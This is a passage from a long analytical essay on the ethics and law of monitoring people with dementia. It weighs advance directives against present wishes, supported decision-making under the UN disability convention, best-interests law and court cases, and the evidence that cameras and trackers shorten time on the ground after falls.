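Carter begins with a reply that Dworkin could make to Jaworska. Someone who takes a powerful hallucinogen may express values that clash with everything he believed before, and it would be strange to treat them as really his. Dworkin could say the same about values expressed by people with dementia. Carter agrees that only authentic values should count, but denies that a value has to fit the story of a person's life to be authentic. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a career in music. Carter later realized the music was bad and gave up the idea, and this change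 of character hardly made Carter's values less authentic.

Carter instead adapts a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a preference is authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection. Margo can't reflect like this, so her surrogate must do it for her by imagining Margo as she is today, with only the ability to reflect added. Because Margo is happy every day, Carter concludes that she would reject her directive and keep her preference for living. The imagined Margo must still have dementia because the real one always will. Her case differs from that of an alcoholic who asks his partner to keep the key to the wine cooler even if he begs for it, because his craving will pass.

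Directives would still matter under this proposal. If someone refused a treatment because it was likely to leave her incontinent, her surrogate should assume she still feels that way, unless she has since had episodes of incontinence that didn't seem to bother her. Someone else might refuse resuscitation partly because she doesn't want to live with dementia and partly because she doesn't want to be hurt for a slim chance of survival. If she is later content living with dementia, the first reason may no longer apply even though the second still does. Carter therefore wants people to discuss their reasons when they plan their care.

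The difficulty is that the surrogate has to imagine how Margo would judge her life if she could suddenly reflect on it. She might be dismayed by her condition, as her earlier self expected to be. Carter calls this concern moot because the real Margo will never have it, but she will never carry out the reflection that approves of her life either. Franklin-Hall proposes imagining the person as she was just before her impairments, observing her present life with empathy and knowing that she is about to live it herself. This could easily give a different answer from imagining the present Margo able to reflect, and her daily happiness doesn't show which test to use.

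How Carter's test applies to the camera depends on what the woman's waving means. If she knows that her daughter may be watching and likes it, months of contentment are good evidence that her old refusal no longer represents her, whatever legal force her acceptance has. If she thinks the camera is an ornament, her contentment is no evidence of how she feels about being watched. Her daughter might learn more by noticing whether her mother still pulls up the blanket when a stranger comes in.

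### Why the man takes the tracker off

The man may be pulling the tracker off because he values going out alone, because the strap is too tight or because he doesn't know what it is.

If he is insisting on going out alone, Jaworska would give his wish full authority and expect his surrogate to help him fulfil it. That might still involve a tracker if he means that nobody should walk beside him, since a device in his pocket serves that wish better than a companion or a locked door would. If he means that nobody should know where he goes, no tracker is acceptable. Carter would probably also regard his wish to walk alone as authentic because it has lasted. It was already his reason for agreeing to the tracker.

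The case is much simpler if he wants the tracker off because the strap is tight. On Jaworska's account, that is a desire and not a value, so it doesn't settle whether the family should track him. Carter would treat the discomfort as a temporary factor and consider what the man would prefer without it. Shiffrin's argument would still protect his choice to remove the tracker, because he is controlling what he feels. A looser strap or a belt clip should satisfy all three, and anyone who wants to honour his earlier agreement.

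They disagree more if he is confused. Suppose that each morning he finds an unfamiliar object on his wrist and gets rid of it. Since this expresses no value, Jaworska would look to what he does value, probably his walks, and choose whatever protects them. Carter could disregard what he does during a few bad days with an infection, but not what he does once the confusion is permanent. Even then, the man's behaviour shows a settled dislike of having something on his wrist, not a settled objection to being found. Shiffrin's argument gives the act itself the most weight, provided that he is making a choice and not just brushing the object off without thinking.

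For Dresser and McMahan, his reason matters less than how much remains of the man who agreed to be tracked. If little does, his agreement loses much of its force, and the family has one less reason to track him. That isn't in itself a reason against using the tracker, because they still have to decide whether tracking is good for him as he is now.

His family can test some of these explanations. If he keeps removing a softer strap, soreness probably isn't the cause. They could also hand him the tracker as he reaches for his coat, when he is most likely to connect it with his walk, and see whether he objects. But relatives who want him to wear it have a motive to blame a tight strap when he is in fact refusing the tracker.

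## The view that people should be supported to decide for themselves

Many disability rights advocates object to having a surrogate at all, whether the surrogate follows the person's earlier wishes or their present ones. They want supported decision-making instead, so that nobody has the power to decide for someone with dementia. The main legal basis for this view is Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities.

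Stewart (2025) points out in *Supported decision-making for people living with dementia in NSW* that the treaty was originally meant to help people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness. It also covers people with dementia, but their condition keeps getting worse, and eventually no amount of help will enable them to decide.

### Article 12 and the UN committee

Under Article 12, states must recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to make decisions that others must recognise. States must also give people access to the support they need to use their legal capacity. Any measure that affects it must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", avoid conflicts of interest and undue influence, last as short a time as possible and be reviewed regularly and independently.

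The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a group of independent experts that monitors the treaty, published a radical interpretation of this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The committee separates legal capacity from mental capacity. In its view, people's decision-making skills vary, but everyone has legal capacity because they are human, and a lack of skill never justifies removing it.

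This rules out tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act. The committee objects that states apply such tests to people with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that the tests rest on the false assumption that an assessor can accurately judge what is going on in someone else's mind. Nobody checks whether a healthy man of fifty has weighed the risk of burglary before he refuses a burglar alarm.

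The committee therefore wants states to abolish substitute decision-making rather than keep it alongside support schemes. It defines substitute decision-making as any system that removes someone's legal capacity even for a single decision, lets others appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, or has the decision-maker go by the person's objective best interests.

Ireland's National Disability Authority explains in *Realising Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* that the original text had "and" where it should have had "or". The committee later corrected the mistake. Under the original wording, a court could have imposed a guardian on someone who objected, as long as the guardian followed that person's wishes.

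When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, someone else may decide for them, but must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

In the tracker case, nobody could declare the man incapable and then decide about the tracker for him. His pulling it off would count as communication, because the committee wants states to recognise unconventional and non-verbal forms. Queensland's guardianship law also accepts that people can express preferences by their conduct. His family's job would be to work out what he wants and help him get it, and he would have the right to take risks and make mistakes.

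The camera case is less clear. The committee supports advance planning and thinks people should state in the document when it takes effect, so that this doesn't depend on anyone finding them incapable. The woman presumably meant her statement to apply from the day she signed it, but on the committee's view she still has the legal capacity to change her mind. According to the National Disability Authority, critics complain that the committee has not explained what to do when someone's present will and preferences contradict those they had before losing capacity.

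### What the treaty leaves open

The treaty does not contain the terms "substitute decision-making" or "supported decision-making". Its text neither permits nor prohibits deciding for someone else, and it does not mention assessments of mental capacity. The legal scholars Lucy Series and Anna Nilsson, quoted by the National Disability Authority, think this ambiguity was necessary to reach agreement, because it let states sign even if they could not imagine abolishing guardianship.

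The committee's interpretation is influential but does not bind states. At least 14 states have lodged reservations or declarations about Article 12. Ireland has reserved the right to allow substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances and with safeguards, and Australia, Canada and Norway have taken similar positions. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, a former UN special rapporteur on disability, considers all such reservations and declarations contrary to the treaty's purpose. No state has fully implemented the committee's interpretation.

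The main reason for rejecting that reading, given in the New Zealand Law Commission's *Review of Adult Decision-Making Capacity Law* (2026), is that support cannot meet every person's needs in every situation. The Commission thinks a court sometimes has to appoint a representative to protect someone's equality, dignity and autonomy.

The committee and the Commission disagree less than it seems about people in the last stages of dementia. Both expect someone to decide for a woman who no longer responds to questions, and both want that decision to reflect what mattered to her. They differ more over people who can still object. The Commission would let a court impose a representative on the man in the tracker case if he failed a capacity test and needed one, and the committee would not.

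The committee may have softened its position slightly. In 2019 it recommended that Australia adopt a framework from a law reform report that had defended capacity tests, provided they came with safeguards and an emphasis on support. But it recently advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and all forms of substituted decision-making (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

### How laws provide for support

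Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 replaces a system of wardship from 1871, under which the High Court took over every decision a person might make. The Act instead offers three levels of help:

- **A decision-making assistant** helps someone obtain information, understand the options and tell others what they have decided. The person chooses the assistant and still makes the decision.
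- **A co-decision-maker**, usually a relative or friend, makes certain decisions jointly with the person. A public body, the Decision Support Service, supervises the arrangement.
- **A decision-making representative** makes certain decisions for someone who cannot make them. A court appoints the representative, and the person cannot refuse.

Under the Act, anyone who intervenes must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's "past and present will and preferences". The Act drops the best interests standard, although interveners must still act for the person's benefit. It keeps a capacity test much like the English one, but does not require an impairment of the mind or brain. In the camera case, a representative could not give effect to both the woman's past refusal and her present contentment, and the words "past and present" do not give either priority.

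Victoria's Guardianship and Administration Act 2019, in force since March 2020, lets a tribunal appoint a "supportive guardian" for someone who consents and would have capacity if they had support. Anyone else who needs a decision-maker gets an ordinary guardian, who must follow the person's will and preferences. A guardian who can't determine these must judge what they are likely to be and, as a last resort, promote the person's wellbeing. Guardians may override someone's will and preferences only to prevent serious harm. According to Stewart, the tribunal has found that financial harm and living alone without support services can be serious enough.

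The New Zealand Law Commission's proposals are similar. The Commission would keep a capacity test but have assessors take into account the support available to the person. It would also let people appoint formal supporters, who could obtain information from a bank or care home but could not make or communicate decisions. A supporter's role would end once the person no longer had the capacity to appoint one, so many people with dementia would lose their formal supporter as the disease advanced. A representative might then take over. The government has not yet decided whether to make these proposals law.

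In New South Wales, the Guardianship Act 1987 still makes a person's welfare and interests paramount and treats their views as one consideration. The state's law reform commission proposed a replacement in 2018, but parliament had not adopted it by September 2025. The state's public guardian has committed to supported decision-making as a policy. Stewart suggests that an official who followed this policy strictly might be breaching the Act.

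Since November 2025, Australia's federal Aged Care Act has given people in funded aged care a right to make their own decisions, with support if necessary, and to take personal risks. The Act contains no capacity test. New South Wales, like England, keeps a best-interests standard, so a guardian in Sydney deciding about a sensor in a care home bedroom could face two conflicting standards.

### Whether the law changes decisions

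Blake (2025), in *People Living with Dementia*, tried to find out whether Victoria's Act had made a difference. Blake searched the tribunal's decisions for the terms "dementia" and "supported decision-making" and found 24 decisions from 2021 to June 2024. An earlier study by Blake and colleagues found 27 decisions from 2019 and 2020 with the same terms.

None of the 51 decisions included a supportive guardianship order. In the newer set, the tribunal nearly always mentioned the option but asked in only a handful of cases whether the person could show capacity with support. In several others it seemed to dismiss the option because the person lacked capacity, usually relying on medical evidence. This defeats the purpose of the order, which is for people who have capacity only when someone helps them. There were also practical obstacles, such as one person's choice of a supporter who was 92,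 lived many hours away and did not want the job.

The duty to follow people's will and preferences seems to have had more effect. In one case, a retired academic with Alzheimer's wanted to stay at home with her partner of 30 years, but her children wanted her in residential care. The tribunal found that she lacked capacity, but it appointed her partner as guardian so that she could stay at home. It also criticised the children for not exploring whether community services could make that possible. In another case, a woman stayed at home with her husband despite some evidence that he could not give her the care she needed.

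The tribunal doesn't always defer to what people want. In one case, a man with dementia and his wife both wanted him to stay at home, but he had been abusive towards her, and the tribunal concluded that he needed a guardian and residential care.

Blake concludes that the Act's emphasis on will and preferences has led to different outcomes for people with dementia. That may be right, but this study can't establish it. Of the 27 earlier decisions, 19 came after the new Act and only eight before it. Blake does not report how often the tribunal followed people's wishes in each period, and the main evidence is a few striking cases that the tribunal might have decided the same way under the old law. The search for "supported decision-making" also favours cases in which somebody had already raised the idea. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whom Stewart cites, finds the evidence for such effects less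 convincing.

The lack of supportive orders doesn't show that support fails. Cases often reach a tribunal because relatives are fighting or informal care has broken down, and Stewart suggests that by then the dementia may be too advanced for support to restore capacity. None of the decisions Blake describes is about a camera, tracker or sensor.

### Support for a decision about a home sensor

Support is more likely to work earlier and outside a courtroom. In *Supported Decision Making With People at the Margins of Autonomy* (2021), the bioethicists Andrew Peterson, Jason Karlawish and Emily Largent describe how this can work for people whose impairments change over time and who, with help, may be able to make decisions they couldn't make alone. They argue that guardianship may be inappropriate for these people.

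Their account combines two ideas. The social model of disability holds that people are disabled partly by surroundings that do not accommodate them. Relational theories of autonomy hold that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. On this account, needing his sister's help to decide well does not make a man less autonomous.

Peterson and his co-authors set out three steps. The person and the supporter first identify the areas of life where the person needs support, then identify the kinds of support that would help, and finally reach a formal agreement.

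Suppose a widower with mild Alzheimer's lives alone, and his son wants to put motion sensors in every room. The sensors would learn the widower's routine and alert the son's phone to anything unusual. The widower manages his own meals and visitors but gets confused when someone explains several options at once. He asks his sister to help him with decisions about equipment and services, but not about money. In Ireland, he could appoint her as his decision-making assistant.

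Stewart recommends presenting information in a form the person finds easier, allowing more time and improving the setting. The sister therefore comes in the morning, when her brother is clearest, and turns the radio off. She hands him a sensor, and they walk around the house to see where each one would go. She takes one question at a time: what the sensor detects, who finds out, and what would probably happen if he fell without it.

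Vossberg and colleagues found that explanations and props may not be enough. With his agreement, she has the sensors installed for two days and then shows him what his son can see. The phone shows that he got up at ten past two, spent eleven minutes in the bathroom and then opened the fridge. He doesn't care about the fridge, but he is appalled that his son knows about the bathroom.

He decides to have sensors only in the hall and kitchen, and wants them off when a friend stays over. His sister writes this down, reads it back and asks him to explain it in his own words. Because the sensors run every day, she asks him again a week later and every month or so after that. If he had refused all the sensors, her job would have been to help him tell his son.

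This takes far more time than getting a signature, but it led to a better decision than accepting or rejecting the son's original plan would have. Being involved may also be valuable in itself. In a study that Stewart cites, people with dementia said that taking part in decisions affirmed their identity and showed that others still valued them.

### When supporters steer

The sister has an easier job than many supporters because she doesn't receive the alerts. In many families, the only person available to explain a sensor also wants to install it.

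The UN committee says undue influence occurs when a supporter's dealings with the person show signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. A lot of steering is milder. The son might describe a broken hip in detail and mention the bathroom only in passing, or raise the subject the day after a fall. He might say that without the sensors his father will have to move into a care home, which could be a threat or simply true.

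Irish law makes it a crime to coerce someone into a support agreement, including by making a place in a care home depend on signing one. The New Zealand Law Commission would require formal supporters to disclose conflicts of interest and step back unless the person consents. But these rules do little against a son who has no formal role. Blake notes that tribunals often see no need for a guardian when family and friends are coping, and that nobody then knows whether the person's own wishes are guiding the decisions.

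Giving more weight to what people say they want can also make it harder to challenge pressure from others. In another Victorian case, two daughters tried to stop their 79-year-old mother from moving to Queensland with her husband. They alleged family violence, and police had recently been to the home. The tribunal accepted that the husband was domineering but wanted much clearer evidence before it would conclude that her repeated statements were not her genuine wishes. She may well have wanted to go, as she had returned to him twice the year before, but if he was controlling her, a law that defers to her stated wishes helped him.

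This is still a weak argument for going back to surrogates, who don't need to steer anyone because they can simply decide. But surrogates have one advantage, which is that everybody knows who made the decision. If the son talks his father into accepting the bathroom sensor, it will look like the father's own choice.

Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, argues that supporters cannot avoid influencing people, because trying to interpret what someone wants often changes what they want. The widower had no opinion about bathroom records until his sister showed him one. Skowron holds that offering people new options may be acceptable, but undermining their confidence is not. The "best" interpretation therefore comes from a process that respects the person's rights under the treaty as well as the facts about them.

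Those rights include privacy, which the committee specifically requires supporters to respect. A reasonable precaution would be to ensure that whoever receives a device's data is never the only person helping someone decide about the device.

### When will and preferences conflict

The most serious problem for this view is that a person's "will and preferences" can conflict. Their will is their settled values, and their preferences are what they are inclined towards now. The two usually agree, but they may not in the camera and tracker cases. The woman's will was to keep cameras out of her bedroom, but she now seems to prefer to leave this one where it is. The man's will was to keep walking alone, with a tracker if necessary, but he now prefers to take it off.

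Someone has to choose between them, which may reintroduce substitute decision-making under another name. A relative who wants the man tracked can say that his real will is to walk safely, and one who doesn't can point to the drawer. Blake groups Victoria's rule about a person's likely will and preferences with substituted judgment, the standard that supported decision-making was supposed to replace.

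Defenders can reply that the committee did not ban all decisions made on another person's behalf. It objects to imposing a decision-maker on someone and to basing decisions on the person's best interests. This is a fair reading of the general comment, but whoever interprets the person's wishes still has just as much power.

Skowron replies that people interpret each other all the time, not just in desperate cases. They use what they know about someone's character to understand what that person wants at the moment. For example, a patient who tells a nurse "do whatever you like" may be giving in because he feels coerced, while a manager who says it to an employee may be showing trust. The woman's daughter needs the same kind of knowledge to tell whether her mother is waving at the camera happily or just being polite. This is a good answer to the charge that interpreting people is suspect in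 itself, but it helps less when the daughter understands both wishes and they conflict.

The New Zealand Law Commission proposes replacing "will and preferences" with "wishes", meaning whatever a person expresses about the decision, and "values", meaning their reasonably stable values, goals, likes and dislikes. If a person's wishes and values are inconsistent, it proposes that the decision-maker balance them in light of how important the values are to the person.

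The proposal works fairly well for the man. He still takes his walks, so they are obviously important to him, which could justify some persistence in finding a tracker he will tolerate. It works less well for the woman, because it doesn't make clear whether privacy is still one of her values if she has stopped caring about it. If it isn't, there is nothing to balance against her present wish. If it is, her daughter has to estimate how much it matters to someone who no longer mentions it. Jaworska and Franklin-Hall disagree about this, and replacing best interests with will and preferences doesn't resolve their disagreement.

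The change does limit the reasons a surrogate can give. To defend the camera, the daughter would have to point to something her mother wants or values, such as staying in her own home, rather than say only that the camera is good for her. Other people who know her mother could dispute whether she wants or values that.

These approaches still allow exceptions for safety. The New Zealand proposals would not let a representative follow someone's wishes if doing so would create a material risk of significant harm, and Victorian guardians can override a person's wishes to prevent serious harm. Under either rule, the man's family would have to show that his walks are dangerous enough to meet the threshold and that the tracker would make them safer.

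## The view that protection comes first

Many relatives, care providers and local authorities would put preventing serious harm first, rather than treat it as an exception to following a person's wishes. They think the person's wishes matter, past or present, but would follow them only as far as safety allows.

### The case for protection

Defenders of this view argue that a person who cannot grasp a danger is not choosing it. Someone who takes a river path knowing that it floods has decided to run that risk. But if a man takes the path because he thinks he is walking to the school he left sixty years ago, he has made no decision about the river, so turning him back doesn't overrule a decision to run the risk.

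In *Supporting safe walking and managing missing incidents in dementia*, Kwok, Dhawan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies of the experiences of people with dementia, their carers and professionals. Some people with dementia kept up their old walking habits after going missing because they were unaware of the risk. One participant, whose family no longer wanted them to walk far, said "they're frightened, but I'm not." The argument for putting protection first applies only if this participant didn't understand the danger, and they may instead have judged correctly that their family worried too much.

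Carers also have to answer for harm they could have foreseen. If the daughter in the camera case knows that her mother falls at night and does nothing, she can hardly justify this afterwards as her mother's choice. Courts take a similar view of their own role. In *PB v RB & Anor*, District Judge Eldergill (2016) quotes a 2007 ruling by another judge, James Munby, that described the court's jurisdiction in such cases as "essentially protective". Munby said that a court may step in to prevent harm that is a real possibility, but not if the risk is merely fanciful.

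The best argument for protection is that it can preserve independence. Kwok and colleagues report that going missing often leads to an early move into a care home, even for people who could have gone on living in the community. One participant in the studies they reviewed was too scared to leave the house for six years. Someone who cares about the man's freedom to walk alone therefore has a reason to want him tracked, since going missing once could end his walks for good. This argument depends on the tracker making such an incident less likely or less serious, and the evidence on that is mixed.

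### The best-interests checklist

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define best interests. Instead, it lists steps that anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must take. In the camera case, the daughter would have to:

- avoid deciding merely on the basis of her mother's age or appearance, or of a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions;
- consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether her mother is likely to regain capacity for this decision, and when;
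- involve her mother in the decision as fully as is reasonably practicable;
- consider her mother's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement from when she had capacity, and the beliefs, values and other factors that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity now;
- consult, where practicable and appropriate, anyone her mother has named, anyone who cares for her or takes an interest in her welfare, and any attorney or court-appointed deputy.

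If the daughter does all this and reasonably believes the camera is in her mother's best interests, she has complied. According to MPS Society's *The Mental Capacity Act 2005 best interests*, decision-makers who can justify their decision are protected from liability. This slightly weakens the argument from foreseeable harm, because the same protection should cover a family that goes through the checklist and decides to let the man walk without his tracker.

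The Act also requires decision-makers to consider whether some other measure would achieve their purpose "as effectively" while limiting the person's rights and freedom less. The answer depends largely on how they describe the purpose. A radar unit might do as well as a camera if the daughter wants to know within minutes that her mother has fallen, but only a camera will let her see what her mother does at night. A Supreme Court judgment in 2026 changed the legal test for deprivation of liberty, but decision-makers must still consider best interests and the least restrictive option, as Chambers and Partners' *Supreme Court judgment on deprivation of liberty* explains.

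No factor on the checklist automatically outranks the others. In a 2009 case, Munby said that the weight of a person's wishes depends on the circumstances, including how close the person is to having capacity, how strong and consistent the wishes are, and how knowing that others were ignoring those wishes might affect the person. The weight also depends on how sensible and practicable the wishes are, and whether they fit the court's overall assessment of the person's best interests. A single factor may have what judges call "magnetic importance" and decide the case.

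### How judges have weighed safety and happiness

Eldergill's 2016 judgment concerned RB, a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Eldergill had allowed her to go home from residential care in 2012 because she had a "strong and consistent wish" to live there, and she stayed for almost three years. After a fall in November 2014, she went into hospital and then into a different care home. Her son asked the court to send her home again.

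By then, RB had no clear idea where home was. Sometimes it was the care home, and sometimes it was a house in the West Indies where she thought her dead mother was waiting. In her flat she had been withdrawn and often depressed, but in the care home she had made friends and slept through the night. Eldergill accepted that she had greatly valued her independence when she had capacity. But he gave more weight to her present happiness than to speculation about what she would think if she briefly regained capacity, and decided that she should stay.

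Physical safety had little to do with the decision, although it looks protective. Eldergill agreed with RB's son that her care needs had not changed enough to stop her going home, and a social worker told the court that the main risk of going home was to her emotional wellbeing. Eldergill also said that a clear and consistent wish to return would have been a "very powerful counter-consideration". On this reasoning, the woman's contentment with the camera would probably outweigh her old refusal. But her case for taking it down is stronger than RB's case for going home, because she put a specific refusal in writing.

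Eldergill had reached a different result in 2014 for Manuela Sykes, an 89-year-old former politician and campaigner who had lived in her London flat for 60 years and whose short-term memory lasted less than a minute. Before she went into hospital in 2012, she had been refusing care, wandering and living in hazardous conditions, and her weight had fallen to 41 kilograms. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Westminster City Council v Manuela Sykes* (2014), she had written a year earlier that she wanted to stay in her own home for as long as feasible, and she still objected strongly to the nursing home. Eldergill allowed a one-month trial at home. He thought that "several last months of freedom" were worth having for many people with serious progressive illnesses, even if they involved some distress.

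Sykes's past and present wishes were consistent, which made the danger easier to accept. But judges sometimes put protection first. In *Fighting ever increasing odds against a draconian intervention*, Ruck Keene discusses a 2021 case in which the court ordered a 76-year-old woman with vascular dementia to move from her own home to a care home after relations between her son and her care workers broke down.

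### How monitoring could increase freedom

Some defenders of monitoring deny that it trades freedom for safety. They compare a tracker with what the family would do without one. *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia* lists physical barriers, restraints and drugs among the methods used to manage wandering. Kwok and colleagues report that carers at home often use restraints and medication without the person's consent. A tracker restricts a person much less than a locked door or a sedative does.

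A good example is Mrs L, a 93-year-old with Alzheimer's who had lived in the same flat for about 39 years. 39 Essex Chambers' *W City Council v Mrs L* (2015) describes how carers visited three times a day and she went in and out of her garden as she liked. At night, door sensors would alert one of her daughters if Mrs L left, or the emergency services if the daughter was unavailable. Nothing had ever triggered them. Without the sensors, her family might have locked her in at night or moved her into a care home.

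This argument reflects a wider change in dementia care. Howes, Denier and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Ethics of Locator Devices in Dementia Care*, say that carers have moved from trying to prevent all wandering to reducing its risks and promoting safer walking. Frequent wandering can cause weight loss, exhaustion and falls, and people who get lost may be seriously hurt or die. But wandering is also exercise and a way to explore or keep up a habit, and it may be meaningful to the person even if others don't understand why.

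Estimates of how many people with dementia wander range from 15% to 60%. Kwok and colleagues estimate that 37% to 40% go missing at least once, and say that these episodes are associated with drowning, traffic accidents and other severe harm. The review counts people as missing when they are not where their carers expect and nobody knows where they are, so the figure can include people who are not hurt. One carer described how her mother came downstairs from a neighbour's flat to find "half the police force there".

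Safer walking doesn't always require a device. A Swedish study in the review observed five people with dementia who had each gone missing before. They navigated by landmarks, repeated the same loop in familiar areas, and kept to routes where they could see houses and other people. A family looking for a less restrictive option should consider helping with habits like these before buying a tracker.

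### Whether the lock really goes

Monitoring increases freedom only if it replaces something more restrictive. Howes and colleagues warn that carers may keep restricting someone's movements after the device arrives, so that the person has the burden of wearing it while the carers get all the benefit. Even Mrs L's family kept the fence and two gates they had put up around the garden, so the sensors helped her to move freely around her home but not around the neighbourhood.

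The comparison also depends on who decides what the alternative is. A son who says his father must wear a tracker or stay behind a locked door is usually the one who would lock it. If a neighbour could walk with his father twice a week, the tracker should be compared with that instead. The man in the tracker case already goes out without his tracker, so wearing it would make him freer only if his family would otherwise stop him, or if it let him do something new, such as walk after dark. His family should be able to name that benefit before they insist on the tracker, and check later that he is getting it.

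Monitoring may also replace carers. Before the Sykes case reached court, senior managers at the council had advised that a 24-hour live-in carer would cost too much. A council facing that cost has an obvious reason to prefer sensors, but sensors can't do everything a carer does. RB most needed company and reassurance. A fall detector in her flat could have called for help, but she would still have been frightened and alone.

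A working tracker doesn't help anyone cross a road, and a device can even leave someone less safe if others rely on it too much. One participant in the review said their device hadn't worked for months, and that people had stopped checking on them because they "thought I was protected".

Sometimes the main benefit is the carer's peace of mind. Some family carers interviewed in Germany for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* were willing to restrict a relative's privacy to guarantee their safety, and several hoped that a GPS bracelet would spare them constant worry. Such relief isn't guaranteed. Carers interviewed in Texas for *Barriers and Facilitators to Technology Use Among Caregivers of Homebound Older Adults* (Katigbak, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) valued the reassurance technology gave them, but also found it a source of expense and strain.

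Under English law, a carer's relief can't justify monitoring by itself, because the test is the best interests of the person who lacks capacity. It can still count indirectly, since a daughter who can't sleep without a camera may soon be too tired to keep her mother at home. She should give that as her reason, because people can then look for other solutions, such as a paid carer two nights a week. Some carers put their relative's comfort first. One carer interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* decided not to use a door alarm for fear that it would frighten their relative.

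### The dignity of risk

The main objection to putting protection first is that taking risks is part of adult life, and that removing every risk from someone's life treats them as less than an adult. Disability advocates call this idea the dignity of risk. Munby made a related point in the 2007 case, which *What good is it making someone safer* (Kitzinger, 2022) quotes at length. He asked, "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" He wrote that making someone safer can take away too much of their happiness, and that courts should tolerate "manageable or acceptable risks".

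Kitzinger's example is T, a woman in her nineties with Alzheimer's and diabetes. She entered a care home in 2020 to see if she would like it, and within weeks she was asking to go home. At a hearing in May 2022, the council still called a trial at home "too great a risk to be borne", partly because it wasn't sure her carers would monitor her blood sugar correctly. A district nurse had already trained T's friend to do the test, and nurses would visit twice a day. The judge found the risks manageable and ordered that she go home in June.

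T's case shows why institutions tend to be too cautious. If she had collapsed at home, people would have asked who had let her go, but few would have asked the council about the months of unhappiness its caution had caused her. Eldergill similarly noted in the Sykes case that detention has its own risks, including the loss of self-esteem, dignity and contact with family.

Defenders of protection can reply that there is dignity in facing a risk only if one knows about it. A climber who accepts the chance of a fall deserves respect for her decision, but a man who steps in front of a bus because he no longer understands traffic has not decided to take a risk. That is true of the man, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Although T could not weigh the risks of going home, she knew she wanted to be there, and a judge could weigh the risks for her in light of that wish. The case for putting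 protection first is strongest when the danger is serious and likely, and when avoiding it takes away little that the person values.

Munby's question also gives no reason to object to the camera, which makes nobody miserable. Someone who objects to the camera has to argue that constant protection can be disrespectful even to a person who is happy with it, which is closer to Dworkin's view than to Munby's.

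### The tracker on the ankle

In an Impact Ethics article, the Canadian researchers Madalena Liougas and Alisa Grigorovich describe Robert Jenkins, a composite character based on their research. He is 83, has moderate dementia and often wanders onto other floors of his care home. The home introduces trackers, and his daughter gladly consents because she thinks one will keep him safer. At first he seems to like the wristband, which looks to him like a watch. A few days later he starts pulling it off, and eventually he refuses to wear it, shaking his head, flushing and breathing fast. The staff put it on his ankle instead, where he is less likely to notice it.

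Ontario law requires his daughter to decide in his best interests and to consider his prior and current wishes, values and beliefs. Liougas and Grigorovich say that care homes often treat a relative's consent as permanent. They think the staff should have responded to his repeated refusals by reconsidering the tracker with him and his daughter and looking for alternatives.

They are right, and someone who puts protection first should agree. The home wanted to find him for medication and activities, measure how much time he spent in places like the garden, and collect data that might one day help predict falls. None of this protects him from a serious and immediate danger, and staff could go and look for him.

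The care home staff could tell from the man's distress that he objected. Someone might defend the ankle tracker on the grounds that it won't upset him if he doesn't notice it, but the staff have made it harder for him to object, and they did not find out what was wrong. The man in the tracker case walks near traffic, so his family has a better reason to persist than the care home did. But if they hide the tracker in his coat, they too will lose their best way of finding out whether he minds.

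## Whether monitoring prevents falls and injuries

Using a monitoring device against a person's wishes for the sake of safety is justified only if it makes that person safer. A sensor could do this by bringing help sooner after a fall or by preventing falls. There is fairly good evidence that monitoring brings help sooner, but much weaker evidence that it prevents falls, although councils and manufacturers often report large reductions.

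If the camera only brings help sooner, the woman will fall as often as before and may still break her hip, but she probably won't lie on the floor until morning.

### Getting help sooner

Time on the ground is how long a person lies on the floor after a fall before someone helps them up. A long wait can cause dehydration, pressure sores, hypothermia and muscle breakdown that damages the kidneys. *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) cites a French source that links more than an hour on the ground to a 50% higher death rate over the next six months. Some of that difference is probably due to frailty, because the people who lie there longest were often already the most ill, so helping them up sooner wouldn't remove all of the extra risk.

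Call alarms are of little use to many people with declining mental capacity. In a Cambridge study of people over 90, 94% of those in institutions who had a call alarm and couldn't get up after a fall did not use it. Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021) cite this finding in *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, their study of a camera system that needs no action from the person who has fallen.

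The system, SafelyYou, uses computer vision to detect a person on the floor. The company installed it in the bedrooms of 66 residents with dementia in six Californian care homes, after relatives had consented and the residents had not objected. The study had three stages:

- In November and December 2017, the cameras recorded falls but staff did not regularly see the recordings.
- From January to April 2018, staff reviewed recordings of falls every week but received no live alerts.
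- From May to August 2018, staff also got a phone call whenever the system detected a fall.

Mean time on the ground dropped from 43.2 minutes in the first stage to 22.9 in the second and 13.6 in the third. The medians were lower (23.3, 11.5 and 9.3 minutes) because a few very long waits raised the means. In the first stage, 8 of 26 residents' falls led to more than an hour on the ground, compared with none of the 141 falls in the last stage.

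These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and all ten authors had worked for the company, advised it or owned its stock. The first stage included only 26 falls, so the true share of waits over an hour could have been from about 17% to 50%. Some residents fell far more than others (one fell 49 times in ten months), so a few people could have greatly affected the averages.

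About two-thirds of the improvement came before the live alerts began. Staff may have changed their rounds after watching the recordings, or moved faster because they knew the cameras were timing them. The median wait for staff to arrive was slightly shorter during the weekly reviews (2.4 minutes) than with live alerts (2.8 minutes). The alerts probably did most to prevent the rare, very long waits, which are the most dangerous.

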